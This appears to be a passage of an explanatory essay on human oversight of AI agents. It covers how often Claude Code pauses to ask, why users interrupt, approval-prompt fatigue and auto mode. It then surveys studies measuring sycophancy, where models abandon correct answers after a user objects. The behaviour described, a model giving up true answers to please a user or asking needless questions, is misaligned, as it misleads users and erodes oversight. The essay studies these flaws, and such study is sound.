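The earlier figures on Claude Code come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. In that study, experienced users interrupted Claude Code more often than new users did, but also let it run without approval more often.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and, in the version of the summary that CFA UK reposted, more than twice as often as people stepped in. Claude itself sorted the reasons for a large sample of these stops:

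| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **To offer a choice of approaches** | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| **To gather diagnostic information or test results** | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| **To clarify a vague request** | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| **To request credentials or access** | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
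| **To get approval before acting** | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one stop in nine was a request for approval, the kind of question Tong's robot asks. In most of the others, the agent asked for something it needed from the user. Users most often interrupted to give the agent context or a correction. In some of these cases the agent must have failed to ask when it should have, but users will also have stepped in to fix mistakes that no question would have prevented.

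Asking more often on harder tasks is a good sign, but Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. The data include how often it asked but not which turns without a question needed one, so they can't be used to calculate the two error rates that the benchmarks measure. The rise in interruptions is also hard to interpret, because experienced users may attempt harder work. The data also come from one company's users, nearly all of them writing software, which people can run to see whether it works.

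Claude Code's default settings also require the user to approve each action, regardless of the model's own assessment. These prompts appear for safe and harmful actions alike, so a prompt has a ratio of 1 and gives the user no information about whether the action is safe. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article, puts their approval rate at 93%. Even a careful user would approve most prompts if most actions are harmless, but the prompts leave her in the position of the warehouse operator whose robot asks about nearly every shelf. She may treat a serious question from the model as another routine prompt.

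For the same reason, the programmer Simon Willison argued in August 2026 that Anthropic's auto mode, which screens actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one, was better than constant approval prompts. He also pointed out that it would have missed 11% of the cases in Anthropic's figures. Replacing the prompts would at least make the model's own questions easier to notice.

People also supervise agents less as the work gets more complex, so more depends on whether the agent decides to ask. On Anthropic's service for outside developers, people were involved in some way in 87% of the simplest actions and 67% of actions that were part of complex goals. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

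### When a user says that the answer is wrong

When a user disputes a model's answer, the model can err by giving up a right answer or by keeping a wrong one.

The first mistake is a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of medical and mathematical questions in which, after the user disagreed, models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases. If those cases include ones where the first answer was already wrong, the rate among right answers was higher.

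For the second mistake, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) has figures for Gemini 3 Flash from September 2026. A language model inserted errors in a set of answers, for example by swapping one name for another, and wrote a user's reply to each.

| What the user says | Gemini 3 Flash fixes the error |
|---|---|
| **Nothing about the error** | 81.7% |
| **Only that the answer is wrong** | 84.9% |
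| **What the problem is, without the solution** | 90.9% |

The model failed to fix about 15% of the errors after a bare "wrong" and 9% after a specific objection. The bare objection raised the repair rate by only three percentage points, because the model could find most planted errors by checking again. In one of the four groups of tests, the bare objection made repair less likely. Naming the problem helped three times as much, but people often leave out the relevant fact.

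These two studies used different models and questions, so they don't give us both error rates for any one model. Suppose, though, that a model abandons 15% of its right answers when a user disputes them and repairs 85% of its wrong ones. If she disputes 100 answers, 95 of which were right, the model loses about 14 right answers and repairs about 4 wrong ones. Her corrections do more harm than good, although the model handles each kind of case correctly 85% of the time.

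Now suppose she is five times as likely to dispute a wrong answer as a right one. Of 100 disputed answers, about 79 were right. The model changes about 12 of those to wrong answers and fixes about 18 of the other 21, so her corrections help overall. At these rates, they help whenever fewer than 85% of the answers she disputes were right. A developer therefore can't tell whether a model yields too easily without knowing who will be correcting it.

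*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the first half of this point about models that review their own work without outside objections. A model that is usually right has more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix, so spoiling a small share of the right answers can cancel out fixing a much larger share of the wrong ones. A good supervisor changes the mix of right and wrong answers under review by objecting selectively, as a good agent does by asking selectively.

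Counting changed answers also doesn't show how far a model moved or whether it should have moved at all. *BASIL* (2025) measures this by asking a model for a probability three times: with no opinion attached, with a third party's belief stated, and with the user's belief stated. It measures each shift as a change in log-odds. Suppose a model starts at 80% (4 to 1), falls to 60% (1.5 to 1) when a third party doubts the claim, and falls to 40% (0.67 to 1) when the user doubts it instead. The model has treated the third party's doubt as evidence of about 2.7 to 1 against the claim, and the user's as evidence of 6 to 1. If the user knows no more than the third party, the extra shift is deference to the user.

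*BASIL* also compares each probability with the one that Bayes' rule requires. The two measures can disagree because an initially overconfident model may move closer to the right probability by giving in to the user. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, 2025 work on the same comparison shows that models move further towards the user's belief than rational inference allows.

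*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) criticizes most tests for treating any change from the model's first answer as giving in. It argues that yielding and resisting both come from how a model updates its beliefs, so a test should first record the model's own judgement and then vary the conditions of the disagreement. Otherwise, training a model simply to stick to its first answer could make it ignore good corrections as well as bad ones.

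The user's private information makes this a practical worry. On a medical or mathematical question, the user may know no more than anyone else, in which case a large shift towards her view is hard to justify. But if the executive says she would rather have a slow login than failed ones, the model should move almost all the way to her view, because she knows which she prefers.
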